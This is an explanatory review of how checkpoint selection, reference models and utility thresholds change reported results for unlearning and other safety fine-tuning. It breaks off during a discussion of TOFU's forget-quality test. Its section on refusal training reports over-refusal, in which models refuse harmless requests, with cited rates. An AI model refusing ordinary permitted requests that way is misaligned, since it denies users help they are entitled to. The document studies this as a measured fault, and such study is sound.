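# How stopping rules, reference models and utility thresholds shape reported results in safety fine-tuning

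## From a training run to a reported score

Safety fine-tuning is further training that makes an existing AI model safer. Developers use it to remove dangerous or private knowledge from a model, to make it refuse harmful requests, or to make it more resistant to attack. Researchers publish scores for the methods they invent, and others use those scores to decide which methods work best. But training changes a model gradually, so a single run produces a long series of slightly different models, and the published score normally describes one of them. The score therefore depends on which model the researchers picked, what they compared it with, and how much lost ability they would tolerate.

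A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model saved during training. Researchers use a *stopping rule* to choose which checkpoint to evaluate and report. They can train to the end and then go back to an earlier checkpoint. The *original model* is the model before the safety training under study. *Utility* is performance on tasks that the safety training should leave intact, such as answering general-knowledge questions.

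### Three kinds of safety training

*Unlearning* is training that aims to remove the influence of chosen data or knowledge from a model. The data to be forgotten is the *forget set*, and the data whose influence should stay is the *retain set*. The surest way to unlearn the forget set is to train the model again without it. The resulting *retrained model* is the standard for perfect unlearning, but retraining costs too much to be practical, as Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *MUSE*, a benchmark that uses news articles and the Harry Potter books. Practical methods therefore approximate the retrained model. The crudest, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, so that the model gets steadily worse at predicting that text. Gradient difference does the same while also training normally on the retain set. These methods usually reduce the model's utility.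 When Shi and colleagues ran plain gradient ascent on their news articles, the model's score on questions about the forget set fell from 63.9 to 0, and its score on questions about the retain set fell from 55.2 to 0.

*Under-unlearning* changes a model's behaviour on the forget set less than retraining would, and *over-unlearning* changes it more. Both can leak private information through *membership inference*, a test for whether an example was in the training data. The test is commonly based on how well the model predicts the example. Unusually good prediction suggests a training example. After over-unlearning, unusually bad prediction does too, because the model would do better on text it was never trained on. Unlearning may also hide the knowledge without removing it. Researchers check for this with a *relearning test*, in which they briefly train the unlearned model further and see whether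 the knowledge returns.

Refusal training fine-tunes a model on harmful queries paired with refusals (*Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, 2026). The typical damage is *over-refusal*, the refusal of a harmless request. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, give the examples "How do I shoot someone?" and "Where can I shoot a good photo?" A model that has learned to react to the word "shoot" will refuse both. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* traces the problem to the training queries, which mix harmless wording with harmful wording, so the model learns to treat either as a cue to refuse. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, also describe over-refusal as a frequent side effect of safety training.

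Refusing too much and complying too much need to be measured separately. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measure the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses and the share of toxic prompts that it answers with unsafe content. On one benchmark, these rates were 11.12% and 0.30% for Llama-3-8B, and 0.26% and 29.71% for DeepSeek-R1-7B. Across all 21 models in the audit, the two rates were almost uncorrelated, so a high refusal rate is poor evidence of safety. But the audit compared finished models from different makers, which leaves open whether one rate rises as the other falls within a single training run, where a stopping rule operates.

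*Adversarial training* has its classic setting in image classification. An attacker changes an image very slightly and the classifier mislabels it, so the defender trains on altered images in place of clean ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, write the goal as

min over θ of Σᵢ max over δ of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its correct label, δ the attacker's alteration, f_θ the classifier with parameters θ, and ℓ the loss, a measure of how wrong the classifier's output is. In the inner maximum, the attacker chooses the permitted δ that makes the loss largest, and in the outer minimum, the defender chooses θ to make that loss as small as possible. A common rule lets the attacker shift each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. *Robust error* is the error rate on inputs that an attacker has altered within the stated limit,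 and *standard error* is the error rate on unaltered inputs. Reducing robust error tends to raise standard error, and some training methods are designed to balance the two.

### A path and one point on it

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) tracked unlearning runs in *TOFU*, a benchmark in which models learn and then unlearn facts about made-up authors. They plotted utility against "forget quality" after each epoch (here, one pass through the forget set). Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's answers with the retrained model's. A high value means that the test does not detect a difference between them. Ideally, forget quality would rise with no loss of utility. In most runs, utility fell as forget quality rose. In a few, utility collapsed as forget quality rose, then recovered as forget quality fell. Some models were producing gibberish after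 two epochs.

A single epoch can change the reported score by many orders of magnitude. In one run tabulated in *CE-U* (2025), forget quality was about 10⁻⁸ after the first epoch, 0.72 after the second and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ after the third. Utility fell from 0.55 to 0.06 to 0.01 over the same epochs. The second checkpoint looks like near-perfect unlearning on forget quality alone, but its low utility suggests a badly damaged model that briefly resembled the retrained one as it deteriorated.

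The settings that authors normally report also do not always determine the course of a run. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that, with the same settings and random seeds, runs took entirely different courses when the researchers switched on gradient checkpointing. This is a memory-saving technique, unrelated to saved checkpoints, that should not affect the outcome.

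A training run produces a series of checkpoints, but comparison tables tend to give each method one row. *ShadowBench* (2026) trained each method under a grid of settings, discarded checkpoints with perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) above 100, and kept one checkpoint per method for the resource-intensive final tests. Reducing a run to one result like this requires choosing when to stop, which model to match and how much utility to preserve.

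Training length affects the score even when nothing else changes. Maini and colleagues trained every method for five epochs. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) increased training from five epochs to ten, and most of its best methods then produced more forgetting but slightly worse results on the retain set. More training is not always better. Rice and colleagues found that in image classifiers the most robust checkpoint may come well before the end of the run.

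The choice of reference model determines what counts as a good score. The target is zero if the aim is to remove as much as possible, but if the aim is to imitate a model retrained without the data, the target is that model's score, which can be well above zero. Shi and colleagues' retrained model still scored 33.1 on questions about the news articles missing from its training, presumably because a partly right guess earns partial credit. An unlearned model that scores 10 on those questions is therefore better than one that scores 30 if the aim is removal, but worse if the aim is imitation.

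Authors can set a *utility threshold*, the lowest utility at which a result still counts. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, include one in their general test of success. The target's remaining influence must be at most ε, utility at least η and the change in unrelated behaviour at most κ, and researchers must declare all three limits before they judge the result. A *trade-off curve*, also called the Pareto frontier, shows the best safety score reachable at each level of utility, so authors don't have to commit to one threshold.

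### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two unlearning methods, A and B, each run for three epochs from the same original model. That model has a utility of 60 and 80% residual hazardous knowledge, meaning it answers 80% of a set of dangerous test questions correctly.

| Checkpoint | A: residual knowledge | A: utility | B: residual knowledge | B: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
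| Original model | 80% | 60 | 80% | 60 |
| Epoch 1 | 40% | 56 | 60% | 59 |
| Epoch 2 | 30% | 54 | 35% | 55 |
| Epoch 3 | 28% | 53 | 15% | 45 |

If training stops after one epoch, A removes more, with 40% left compared with 60% for B. If it stops after three, B removes more, with 15% left compared with 28% for A. A paper might instead report the last checkpoint with a utility of at least 54. That rule selects epoch 2 for both methods, and A leads with 30% left compared with 35% for B. Lowering the threshold to 45 selects epoch 3 for both, where B leads.

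Now suppose that a retrained model would have 34% residual knowledge and the aim is to come as close to that as possible. At epoch 2, B is one percentage point away and A is four points away, which is the closest A gets. B therefore does better on this measure, even though A removed more knowledge by that epoch.

The ranking is more sensitive to the threshold than these cases suggest. Raising the threshold from 54 to 55 disqualifies A's second checkpoint but not B's, which puts B ahead with 35% residual knowledge to A's 40%. Raising it to 56 disqualifies B's second checkpoint too, and A leads again. The lead changes because no checkpoint in the table beats another on both measures. In order of falling utility, the six trained checkpoints have 60, 40, 35, 30, 28 and 15% residual knowledge. All six lie on the joint trade-off curve, with A and B alternating. Choosing a single winner therefore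 requires a rule that the data alone cannot provide.

In *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024), direct fine-tuning did better early in training, but the offset method balanced forgetting and retention better once direct fine-tuning began to damage knowledge outside the forget set. In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) found that gradient ascent removed more of the targeted knowledge than a rival method but kept less of everything else, and that the raw scores didn't clearly show which method was better.

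The largest reversal is in *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), which ranked eight methods by an overall score between 0 and 1. When the score included closeness to the retrained model on membership inference tests, gradient difference came last with 0.009. Without that component, it came first with 0.87 on the same models. Gradient difference had forgotten far more than retraining would have, which is good if the aim is to forget as much as possible but bad if the aim is to match the retrained model.

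### Incomparable results and gamed results

Good-faith differences in method can explain much of the disagreement between published scores. Maini and colleagues trained for a fixed five epochs. Shi and colleagues allowed up to ten and stopped sooner if utility fell below the retrained model's. *ShadowBench* uses a perplexity limit that does little more than screen out collapsed models. Each rule is sensible for its purpose. Unlearning benchmarks also often use their own criteria for utility, according to *SoK* (2025), a review of the field. Results produced under such different choices are *incomparable*, so a reader learns little about the methods by comparing them.

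A result is *gamed* when someone made the choice for its effect on the score. Suppose that A's developers can see the whole invented table. If they declare that unlearning should preserve 90% of the original utility, the threshold is 54 and A wins. B's developers might ask for 75%, which lowers the threshold to 45, and B wins. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) also required 75% in *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, an unlearning contest whose winner depended on that requirement. Both percentages are round and easy to defend. If each group settled on its percentage before training, the two results are incomparable. A group that instead tried several percentages and kept the flattering one has gamed its result, though the published table would look the same.

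This makes gaming hard to prove from a paper, and the nearest evidence is about a milder habit. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022), a review, reports that researchers often tune their favoured algorithm for the best possible result while leaving the methods they compare it with poorly tuned. Some of this may just be enthusiasm, but it affects a ranking in the same way as deliberate gaming. Picking a checkpoint offers a similar opportunity to favour a method, because it requires no further training once the run is over.

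The two problems also need different remedies. Authors can guard against gaming by fixing the rule before they see the scores. *H2DF* (2026), which presents an unlearning method that sets a target range for each example to be forgotten, did this for one set of runs. It screened checkpoints on 200 validation examples and took the one at which the share of examples still below their range was closest to half. It chose this rule, which it calls a practical heuristic, before the full evaluation to avoid selecting directly on the test results it would report. Fixing a rule in advance doesn't make results comparable across papers, since another group can fix a different one. To compare results, readers need either a common rule or enough of each training path to apply one themselves.

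## When unlearning stops

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because its objective improves whenever the forget set becomes less likely under the model, and there is no limit to how unlikely a text can become. Unless someone stops the run, it will keep damaging the model long after the model has forgotten the data. Researchers have used quite different criteria to decide when to stop, including the number of epochs, the model's utility, its error on the forget set and its preference for particular words.

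### A fixed number of epochs

The simplest stopping rule fixes the length of training in advance, as Maini and colleagues did with five epochs. This appears to treat every method alike, but an epoch contains more updates as the forget set grows. Shi and colleagues unlearned sets of news articles ranging from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and found that utility fell as the sets grew. One epoch on the largest set takes about four times as many updates as one on the smallest, so some of the lost utility may come from the extra training rather than from the difficulty of forgetting more text.

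Papers also measure training length in different units, such as steps or epochs. *H2DF* used news articles from the same benchmark and trained for 50 steps of four examples each, which covers 200 of the 888 examples, or less than a quarter of an epoch. Shi and colleagues first checked their models after a whole epoch, by which time gradient ascent had brought utility to zero. In *H2DF*, gradient ascent raised the loss on the retain set from 0.76 to 2.02, which is serious damage but not collapse. *H2DF* also used twice the learning rate and trained only a small set of added weights, so the two papers' gradient ascent results come from rather different procedures.

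Even runs with the same amount of training can produce different results. *Unlearning That Lasts* removed facts about five lesser-known historical topics, either with ten epochs over the questions and five paraphrases of each, or with sixty epochs over the questions alone. One method was negative preference optimisation (NPO), a variant of gradient ascent whose updates weaken once the forget text has become much less likely than it was under the original model. After NPO, the model's accuracy on the forget set was similar in the two runs, at 6% and 3%, but its accuracy on the retain set was 44.8% with paraphrases and 14.1% without.

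### A line for utility: the MUSE benchmark

MUSE uses utility to determine when an unlearning run ends. Shi and colleagues built the benchmark around six properties. Two concern memory: whether the unlearned model continues forget-set passages word for word, and whether it can answer questions about them. The third is privacy leakage, which they measure by comparing membership inference on the unlearned and retrained models. The other three, which matter to whoever deploys the model, are its utility and how well that utility holds up with larger forget sets and with repeated unlearning requests.

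The benchmark has two parts, News and Books. News randomly splits BBC articles collected after August 2023 into a forget set, a retain set and a set that no model trains on. In Books, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is articles from a fan wiki. For each part, the original model and the retrained model are fine-tuned separately from a language model that had seen none of this text. The original model is trained on the forget and retain sets, and the retrained model is trained on the retain set alone. Utility is the average word overlap, on a scale from 0 to 100, between a model's answers to retain-set questions and the correct answers.

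Let U(t) be the utility after epoch t, and U_R the utility of the retrained model. The reported epoch T is then

T = the smallest t from 1 to 10 with U(t) < U_R, or 10 if there is no such t

The table shows the epochs and utilities that Shi and colleagues published in July 2024 for the six methods that they stopped in this way. The KL penalty in two of them discourages the model from departing from the original model's predictions on the retain set. (KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are.)

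| Model or method | News: epoch | News: utility | Books: epoch | Books: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 55.2 | – | 66.9 |
| Retrained model | – | 55.0 | – | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 0.0 | 1 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 7 | 27.3 | 1 | 10.7 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 10 | 44.8 | 5 | 37.2 |
| NPO | 1 | 0.0 | 1 | 0.0 |
| NPO with retain-set training | 10 | 40.5 | 1 | 22.8 |
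| NPO with KL penalty | 10 | 45.4 | 4 | 44.6 |

On News, the original model starts only 0.2 points above the stopping threshold. The 95% confidence intervals run from 50.7 to 59.9 for the original model and from 50.3 to 59.8 for the retrained one, so their scores are statistically indistinguishable. Both models answer the same questions, which makes the comparison somewhat less noisy than the intervals suggest. Even so, slightly worse wording in a few answers is enough to end a run.

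On Books, the original model's utility is 7.6 points below the threshold of 74.5, so the stopping condition is met before unlearning begins. Every run should end after one epoch unless unlearning first raises utility to the threshold or above. Four of the six runs did end at epoch 1. The other two, which used methods with a KL penalty, ended at epochs 4 and 5, with utilities of 44.6 and 37.2.

The News epochs are also hard to reconcile with the rule. Three methods are reported at epoch 10, with utilities between 40.5 and 45.4. Under the rule as stated, each must have stayed at 55.0 or above for nine epochs and then lost roughly 10 to 15 points in the tenth. Gradient difference must have lost about 28 points in its seventh epoch. Shi and colleagues say they used the stopping rule to select all of these epochs.

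The threshold is also unstable. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) tests its own unlearning method on MUSE and reports new scores for the two reference models. On News, the original model scored 54.9 and the retrained model 55.3. On Books, they scored 69.1 and 68.7. By these scores, the stopping condition is met before unlearning begins on News but not on Books, the reverse of what MUSE reported.

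Gradient ascent and NPO show a separate weakness in the stopping rule. The rule is meant to stop a method before it does too much harm, but both methods have zero utility at epoch 1. The rule checks utility only at the end of each epoch and keeps the checkpoint that has already crossed the threshold. Judging by the batch size and passage length in Shi and colleagues' timing tests, an epoch on the News forget set is only about a dozen updates, which was enough to destroy the model's utility. Keeping the previous checkpoint would not help, because that is the original model. Shi and colleagues would have needed to check utility within the epoch.

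The stopping rule also partly explains the finding that most methods lose utility. It selects a checkpoint above the threshold only if utility stays above it for all ten epochs. In every other case, the rule guarantees that the reported utility is below the retrained model's. How much utility each method lost is more informative than whether it lost any.

A rule based on utility alone doesn't show whether a method has forgotten anything, either. Task Vector, another method in MUSE, trains the original model further on the forget set, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original weights. Shi and colleagues used the same utility criterion to choose the multiple. On News, the resulting model had a utility of 55.8, slightly better than the original model's. It also scored 66.2 on questions about the forget set, up from the original model's 63.9.

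### Rewinding to a reference error

A rule can look at the forget set instead. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, did this for image classifiers with a method called SCRUB. Training starts from a copy of the original model and minimises

(α/N_r) Σ d(x_r) + (γ/N_r) Σ ℓ(x_r, y_r) − (1/N_f) Σ d(x_f)

Here x_r and x_f are images from the retain set and the forget set, N_r and N_f are the sizes of those sets, and y_r is the correct label for x_r. d is the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the copy's, ℓ is the ordinary training loss, and α and γ are weights the researchers choose. Because of the minus sign, training pushes the copy's predictions away from the original's on the forget set, and that term sets no limit on how far. The method alternates between an epoch on the forget set and an epoch on the retain set,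 then finishes with several epochs on the retain set alone to repair any damage.

For some purposes the resulting high error on the forget set is what the user wants. If the forget set contains biased or wrong labels, the model should never reproduce them. For privacy it amounts to over-unlearning, so Kurmanji and colleagues added a rewinding step and called the combination SCRUB+R:

1. Collect validation images of the same kind as the forget set. If the forget set contains only one class of image, the validation set contains only that class.
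2. Run SCRUB to the end and save a checkpoint after every epoch.
3. Measure the final model's error on the validation images.
4. Go back to the checkpoint whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure.

In an invented example, error on the forget set is 4%, 9%, 17% and 30% after epochs 1 to 4, respectively, and the final model gets 15% of the validation images wrong. The rule then selects epoch 3.

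The obvious reference is a retrained model's error on the forget set, but retraining takes too much compute. Kurmanji and colleagues reason that the final SCRUB model has forgotten as much as it is going to, so if it still classifies some validation images correctly, it must be generalising from the retain set, as a retrained model would. They report that rewinding greatly improved resistance to membership inference.

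However, if a long run has damaged the final model in general, its error on the validation images will be too high to serve as a reference, and the rule will select a checkpoint where unlearning has gone too far. The closing epochs on the retain set should limit this damage. A user also needs unseen data that resembles the forget set, which is easy to find for a class of images but may be hard to find for one person's records.

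A more direct approach is to run the privacy test throughout training. In *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks*, Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues (2025) measured membership inference after every epoch for SCRUB and two other methods. They argue that the usual comparison of models before and after unlearning does not show when further training starts to do harm.

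### Missing targets

SCRUB+R matches an average, which can be right even when most individual examples are wrong. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, call the underlying difficulty the "missing targets" problem. Each example in the forget set has its own target, the loss a retrained model would have on it. For an unusual example, the target may be far above the original model's loss. For an example with near-duplicates in the retain set, the target may be close to the original loss, because the retrained model would still learn from the duplicates.

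Each example i has a loss ℓᵢ(t) after t steps and a target loss ℓᵢ*. Unlearning should stop for that example at step tᵢ, when its loss first reaches the target. But a run has only one stopping time, T, so it under-unlearns every example with tᵢ > T and, if the losses keep rising, over-unlearns every example with tᵢ < T. If one example reaches its target at step 20 and another at step 60, no single T suits both. With rising losses, stopping at step 40 over-unlearns the first and under-unlearns the second. In practice, nobody knows the targets either.

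Georgiev and colleagues showed the effect by running SCRUB on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. They picked images at random and, for each one, fitted a bell curve to the outputs of many retrained models. As training went on, they tracked how likely the unlearned models' average output was under that curve. The unlearned models matched the retrained ones most closely at different times for different images, and for many images in the forget set the match then got worse.

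The researchers also tested "oracle matching", in which the targets are available and the model is trained to reproduce a retrained model's outputs on the forget set and on a sample of the retain set. Once an example reaches its target, this objective does not push it further. Overshooting became rare, and they could keep training without finding the right moment to stop. The procedure used less than 5% of the computation needed for full retraining.

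Oracle matching is circular in practice because it needs the outputs of the retrained model that unlearning is supposed to replace. Georgiev and colleagues therefore predict those outputs from estimates of how much each training example affects each prediction. This worked nearly as well as oracle matching in their image experiments, but the estimates required training between 1,000 and 40,000 models on different subsets of the data. They treat that training as a one-time step and leave it out of the comparison. An estimator that used about a thousandth of the computation gave worse results. Knowing the targets therefore removes the stopping problem, but obtaining them this way would take far too much computation for a large language model.

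### Target bands

*H2DF* uses a cheaper substitute for the missing targets. Before training, it finds texts that the model never trained on and that resemble each forget-set example in length, subject and original loss. The spread of losses on those texts gives the example a target band from aᵢ to bᵢ. On the MUSE news articles, aᵢ is the median of the comparison losses and bᵢ is their 90th percentile. If sᵢ is the current loss on example i, training minimises the average of

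h(aᵢ − sᵢ) + γh(sᵢ − bᵢ), where h(u) = τ log(1 + exp(u/τ))

The function h is close to zero when u is well below zero and close to u when u is well above it. The first term therefore penalises a loss below the band, and the second penalises a loss above it. The upward push on an example has strength σ((aᵢ − sᵢ)/τ), where σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With the paper's τ of 0.25, the push is at 98% of full strength when the loss is 1 below the band, 50% when it is on the lower edge and 12% when it is 0.5 above that edge, whereas gradient ascent would push at full strength throughout.

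An objective like this still needs a stopping rule. After 40 steps, 57.5% of the 200 validation examples were below their bands, 12.5% were inside and 30% were above. Ten steps later, 28% were below, 16% inside and 56% above. Most examples went from too low to too high without settling in between, presumably because each update also changes the loss on examples other than the ones it was computed from. The loss on the retain set rose from 1.60 to 1.85 over the same ten steps.

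The paper's checkpoint rule, which aims for half of the examples to still be below their bands, selected step 40 in this run. At that step, only one example in eight was inside its band. The rest were split between under-unlearning and over-unlearning, as the missing targets problem would suggest. The bands did help, because in a version without the upper limit, 47% of examples were above the band at step 40 and 79.5% at step 50.

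Changing the random seed affected the outcome much more than choosing between steps 40 and 50. The rule selected step 40 for one seed and step 50 for the other two. For one of those two, 93% of the validation examples were still below their bands at step 50, so the model had barely started to forget when the budget ran out. The average loss on the forget set was 0.96 for that seed and 1.53 for each of the others. A rule that takes the closest available checkpoint always returns one, however far it is from the goal. Readers need to see how close the selected checkpoint came, and *H2DF* recommends reporting the shares of examples below, inside and above the bands throughout training.

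### Stopping during the run

All of these rules except a fixed budget require the researcher to test checkpoints on some set of examples, and several require going back to an earlier one. Di Gennaro and colleagues wanted a method that could stop by itself while training. Their method, MASC (short for margin self-correction), goes through each forget-set text one token at a time. At every position, the model gives each possible next token a score. MASC compares the score of the original token, the one that actually comes next in the text, with the combined scores of its k strongest rivals:

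m = βz(y) − log Σ exp(βz(v))

Here z(y) is the original token's score and the sum runs over the rivals v. A higher β gives the strongest rival more weight in the sum. When β is 1, a model that had to choose among only these k + 1 tokens would pick the original with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the gap. A position counts as a violation if this probability is above a limit ρ. Training lowers the original token's score and raises its rivals' scores only at positions that violate the limit or come close to doing so.

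During training, MASC periodically measures the share of violations in a small random sample of forget-set texts (8 to 16 in the experiments). It stops training once that share is at or below a tolerance α.

The rule guarantees that if the proportion of violations in a text of length L is at most α, and β is 1, the probability that the model reproduces the whole text word for word is at most ρ raised to the power (1 − α)L, with the exponent rounded up. For the TOFU benchmark, the researchers set ρ to 0.7 and α to 0.475. A 100-token answer then has at least 53 positions within the limit, and the bound is 0.7⁵³, or about 6 in a billion. The model may still be able to give the same information in other words, as Di Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge. The guarantee also doesn't cover every text, because the stopping rule uses an average over the sample and some texts may have far more violations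 than others.

MASC took 88 seconds on average on TOFU, compared with 305 to 983 seconds for the six other methods, even without counting the time those methods would need for choosing among checkpoints. But the user still has to choose the tolerance, which serves much the same purpose as choosing a checkpoint. Di Gennaro and colleagues used 0.475 on TOFU, 0.55 on News and 0.10 on Books, so training on News could stop while more than half of the positions were still in violation.

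The number of rivals, k, also affects when unlearning stops. On TOFU, increasing k from 10 to 1,000 moved the stopping point from step 82 to step 74. A measure of how much the model's answers differed from the ones it was meant to forget fell from 0.70 to 0.37, while utility barely changed (0.666 and 0.662). Adding rivals raises their combined score, so the gap closes sooner even if the original token's score has fallen less. A reader who saw only the utility figures could not tell that the model with k = 1,000 had forgotten much less.

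A consistent stopping time did not produce consistent forgetting. Across five seeds on TOFU, MASC stopped after an average of 80 steps, with a standard deviation of 6.5. Its forgetting score had a standard deviation of 0.142, about five times that of the next most variable method.

MASC's stopping rule does not take utility into account, and utility suffered on News, where it was 23.1, compared with 55.3 for the retrained model. MASC scored 19.4 on forget-set questions there, well below the retrained model's 32.6, so it ran too long if the goal is to match the retrained model. MUSE's rule, by contrast, tracks utility but ignores forgetting.

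The share of violations cannot serve as a stopping rule for every method. Di Gennaro and colleagues tried it on gradient difference and on SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO that makes no comparison with the original model. Over the same amount of training, the share fell steadily for MASC but stayed near its starting value for the other two, which would never have triggered the rule. The rule works for MASC because MASC trains directly on the quantity that the rule measures.

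### When more training changes little

The best-performing method does not always depend on the stopping point. *Unlearning That Lasts* removed knowledge about ten famous people from a small language model, with five epochs of training and then with ten. The paper's own method, JensUn, trains the model to answer "No idea" to forget-set prompts while keeping its original predictions on the retain set. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. A forget-set question counts as correct if the model answers any of several phrasings of it correctly.

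| Method | Forget set, 5 epochs | Forget set, 10 epochs | Retain set, 5 epochs | Retain set, 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.6 | 78.6 | 60.8 | 60.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.3 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Gradient difference | 22.1 | 9.2 | 40.4 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 42.0 | 30.5 | 24.4 | 14.5 |
| NPO | 50.4 | 52.7 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| JensUn | 6.1 | 6.1 | 42.4 | 40.0 |

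Doubling the training from five epochs to ten improved forgetting for most methods. Gradient ascent caused the most forgetting at both lengths, but it also erased nearly everything else. Among the methods that left the model working, JensUn caused the most forgetting at both lengths. JensUn also led on fill-in-the-blank questions, with 16.3% after five epochs and 14.3% after ten, compared with 22.3% and 18.7% for gradient difference.

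This is good evidence that JensUn did not come first merely because training stopped at five epochs. Its lead did shrink with more training, however. On the questions in the table, its advantage over gradient difference fell from 16.0 points after five epochs to 3.1 after ten. On the retain set, it went from ahead of NPO to slightly behind. It also went from two points ahead to four points behind on the fill-in-the-blank questions (34.0% against 38.0%). A paper that published only the five-epoch results would name the same winner on forgetting but show a much larger lead.

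JensUn may be less sensitive to the length of training because its objective has a floor. Once the model gives the refusal, there is nothing more to gain. It measures the distance between the model's predictions and its targets with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which, unlike KL divergence, can't grow without limit. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the next word of the refusal. The size of the gradient with respect to the model's scores for the next token is

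- 2(1 − q) for KL divergence
- q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q) for Jensen–Shannon divergence

At the start of unlearning, q is small. If it is 0.01, the two values are 1.98 and about 0.05. KL divergence therefore begins with a large change to the model, while the retain-set part of the objective has no effect because the model has not yet moved. In the paper's comparison, the KL version's response quality dropped early and never recovered.

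Even JensUn can produce a worse model if it is stopped at the wrong time. In the run on historical topics, its performance on the retain set got worse over the first 50 steps, then returned to the original model's level by about step 175. Accuracy on the forget set had reached zero by step 100. A rule that ends the run the first time utility falls below a threshold near its starting value, as MUSE's does on News, could stop JensUn during the early decline if the checks were frequent enough. The reported model would then have less forgetting and lower utility than the model from 150 steps later.

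## Which model an unlearned model is compared with

MUSE's stopping rule and SCRUB+R both use another model's results as their target. The choice of reference model matters just as much after training, because the same checkpoint can succeed when compared with one model and fail when compared with another.

*DP2Unlearning* (Al Mahmud, Jebreel et al., 2025) includes several models' answers to a TOFU question about the jobs of an invented author's parents. The correct answer is a florist and a game developer. A model that never trained on this author answered with an occupational therapist and a meteorologist. A model unlearned with gradient difference answered with a roofer and an optometrist, and one unlearned with gradient ascent wrote about a teacher who asked students for an essay. None of these answers reveals the fact, so all three are fine if the aim is removal. If the aim is to resemble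 a model that never trained on the author, the gradient difference answer is about right and the gradient ascent answer fails.

Researchers judge unlearned models against at least five standards. The table shows the result each would give for a badly damaged model that gets every question about the forget set wrong.

| Standard | Perfect result | Verdict on the damaged model |
|---|---|---|
| One retrained model | The same behaviour as that model | Over-unlearned, if the retrained model gets some questions right |
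| Many retrained models | Outputs that an attacker cannot tell from theirs | Over-unlearned, for the same reason |
| Unseen data | The forget set looks exactly as familiar as text the model never trained on | Passes, if all text looks equally unfamiliar |
| Chance accuracy | The score of a random guesser | Below the target on a multiple-choice test |
| Zero recall | No correct answers | Perfect |

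Gradient ascent produced such a model on MUSE's news articles, perfect by the zero-recall standard and 33 points too low by the retrained one.

The same conflict arises with image generators. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, examined a benchmark in which a generator must unlearn an artistic style and a separate classifier checks whether the style still appears. Two methods scored 98% and 100%, meaning that the classifier almost never recognised the unlearned style in their images. But when asked for Van Gogh's style, models that had never trained on it consistently drew in one particular wrong style, with browns, blues and wavy backgrounds, across different training seeds. The unlearned models' images, by contrast, were inconsistent or had no marked style.

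*Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) scores removal and imitation separately. GPT-4o reads an unlearned model's answer to a TOFU question and judges whether it most resembles the true answer, the retrained model's answer or one of several false answers. The unlearned model earns a point for forgetting whenever GPT-4o does not pick the true answer, and a point for recovery only when GPT-4o picks the retrained model's answer. The roofer and the optometrist would earn the forgetting point but probably not the recovery point, since they match none of the retrained model's inventions.

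### TOFU's truth ratio and forget quality

TOFU compares the unlearned model with one retrained model. Maini and colleagues start from the *truth ratio*, which measures how strongly a model prefers wrong answers to the right one. For a question q it is

R = (average over wrong answers w of P(w | q)^(1/|w|)) / P(c | q)^(1/|c|)

Here c is a paraphrase of the correct answer, w runs over five false answers written in the same form, P is the probability the model gives to an answer, and |w| and |c| are lengths in tokens. The exponents turn each probability into an average per token, so that answers are not penalised for being long. The formula uses a paraphrase because training on one exact wording can inflate the probability of that wording alone. For example, if a model gives the correct paraphrase a probability of 0.6 per token and the false answers 0.3 on average, the ratio is 0.5. If unlearning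 brings both figures to 0.4, the ratio rises to 1, and the correct paraphrase is no longer more probable per token than the false answers are on average.

The next step is to compute the ratio for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained model. Let F_U(x) be the share of questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is at most x, and F_R(x) the same share for the retrained model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks for the largest gap between them:

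D = max over x of |F_U(x) − F_R(x)|

*Forget quality* is the p-value of this test, the probability of a gap at least as large as D if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues treat values below 0.05 as evidence that the models still differ.

They preferred this test to a t-test because a t-test compares only averages, and two quite different distributions can have the same average. They preferred the truth ratio to raw probabilities because two models retrained with different random seeds can give the same answer different probabilities, even though neither has seen the forget set. The test does detect large differences. The p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ when the original model was compared with a retrained one on a forget set of 20 authors.

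### Why a high p-value does not show that two models are equal

Al Mahmud and colleagues make the common mistake of describing the p-value as the probability that the two samples come from the same distribution. It is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the distributions were the same. A high p-value means that the test found no convincing difference, which can happen because the models are alike or because there were too few questions to detect a difference.

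With n questions, and therefore n ratios from each model, the p-value is approximately

p ≈ 2 × [exp(−nD²) − exp(−4nD²) + exp(−9nD²) − …]

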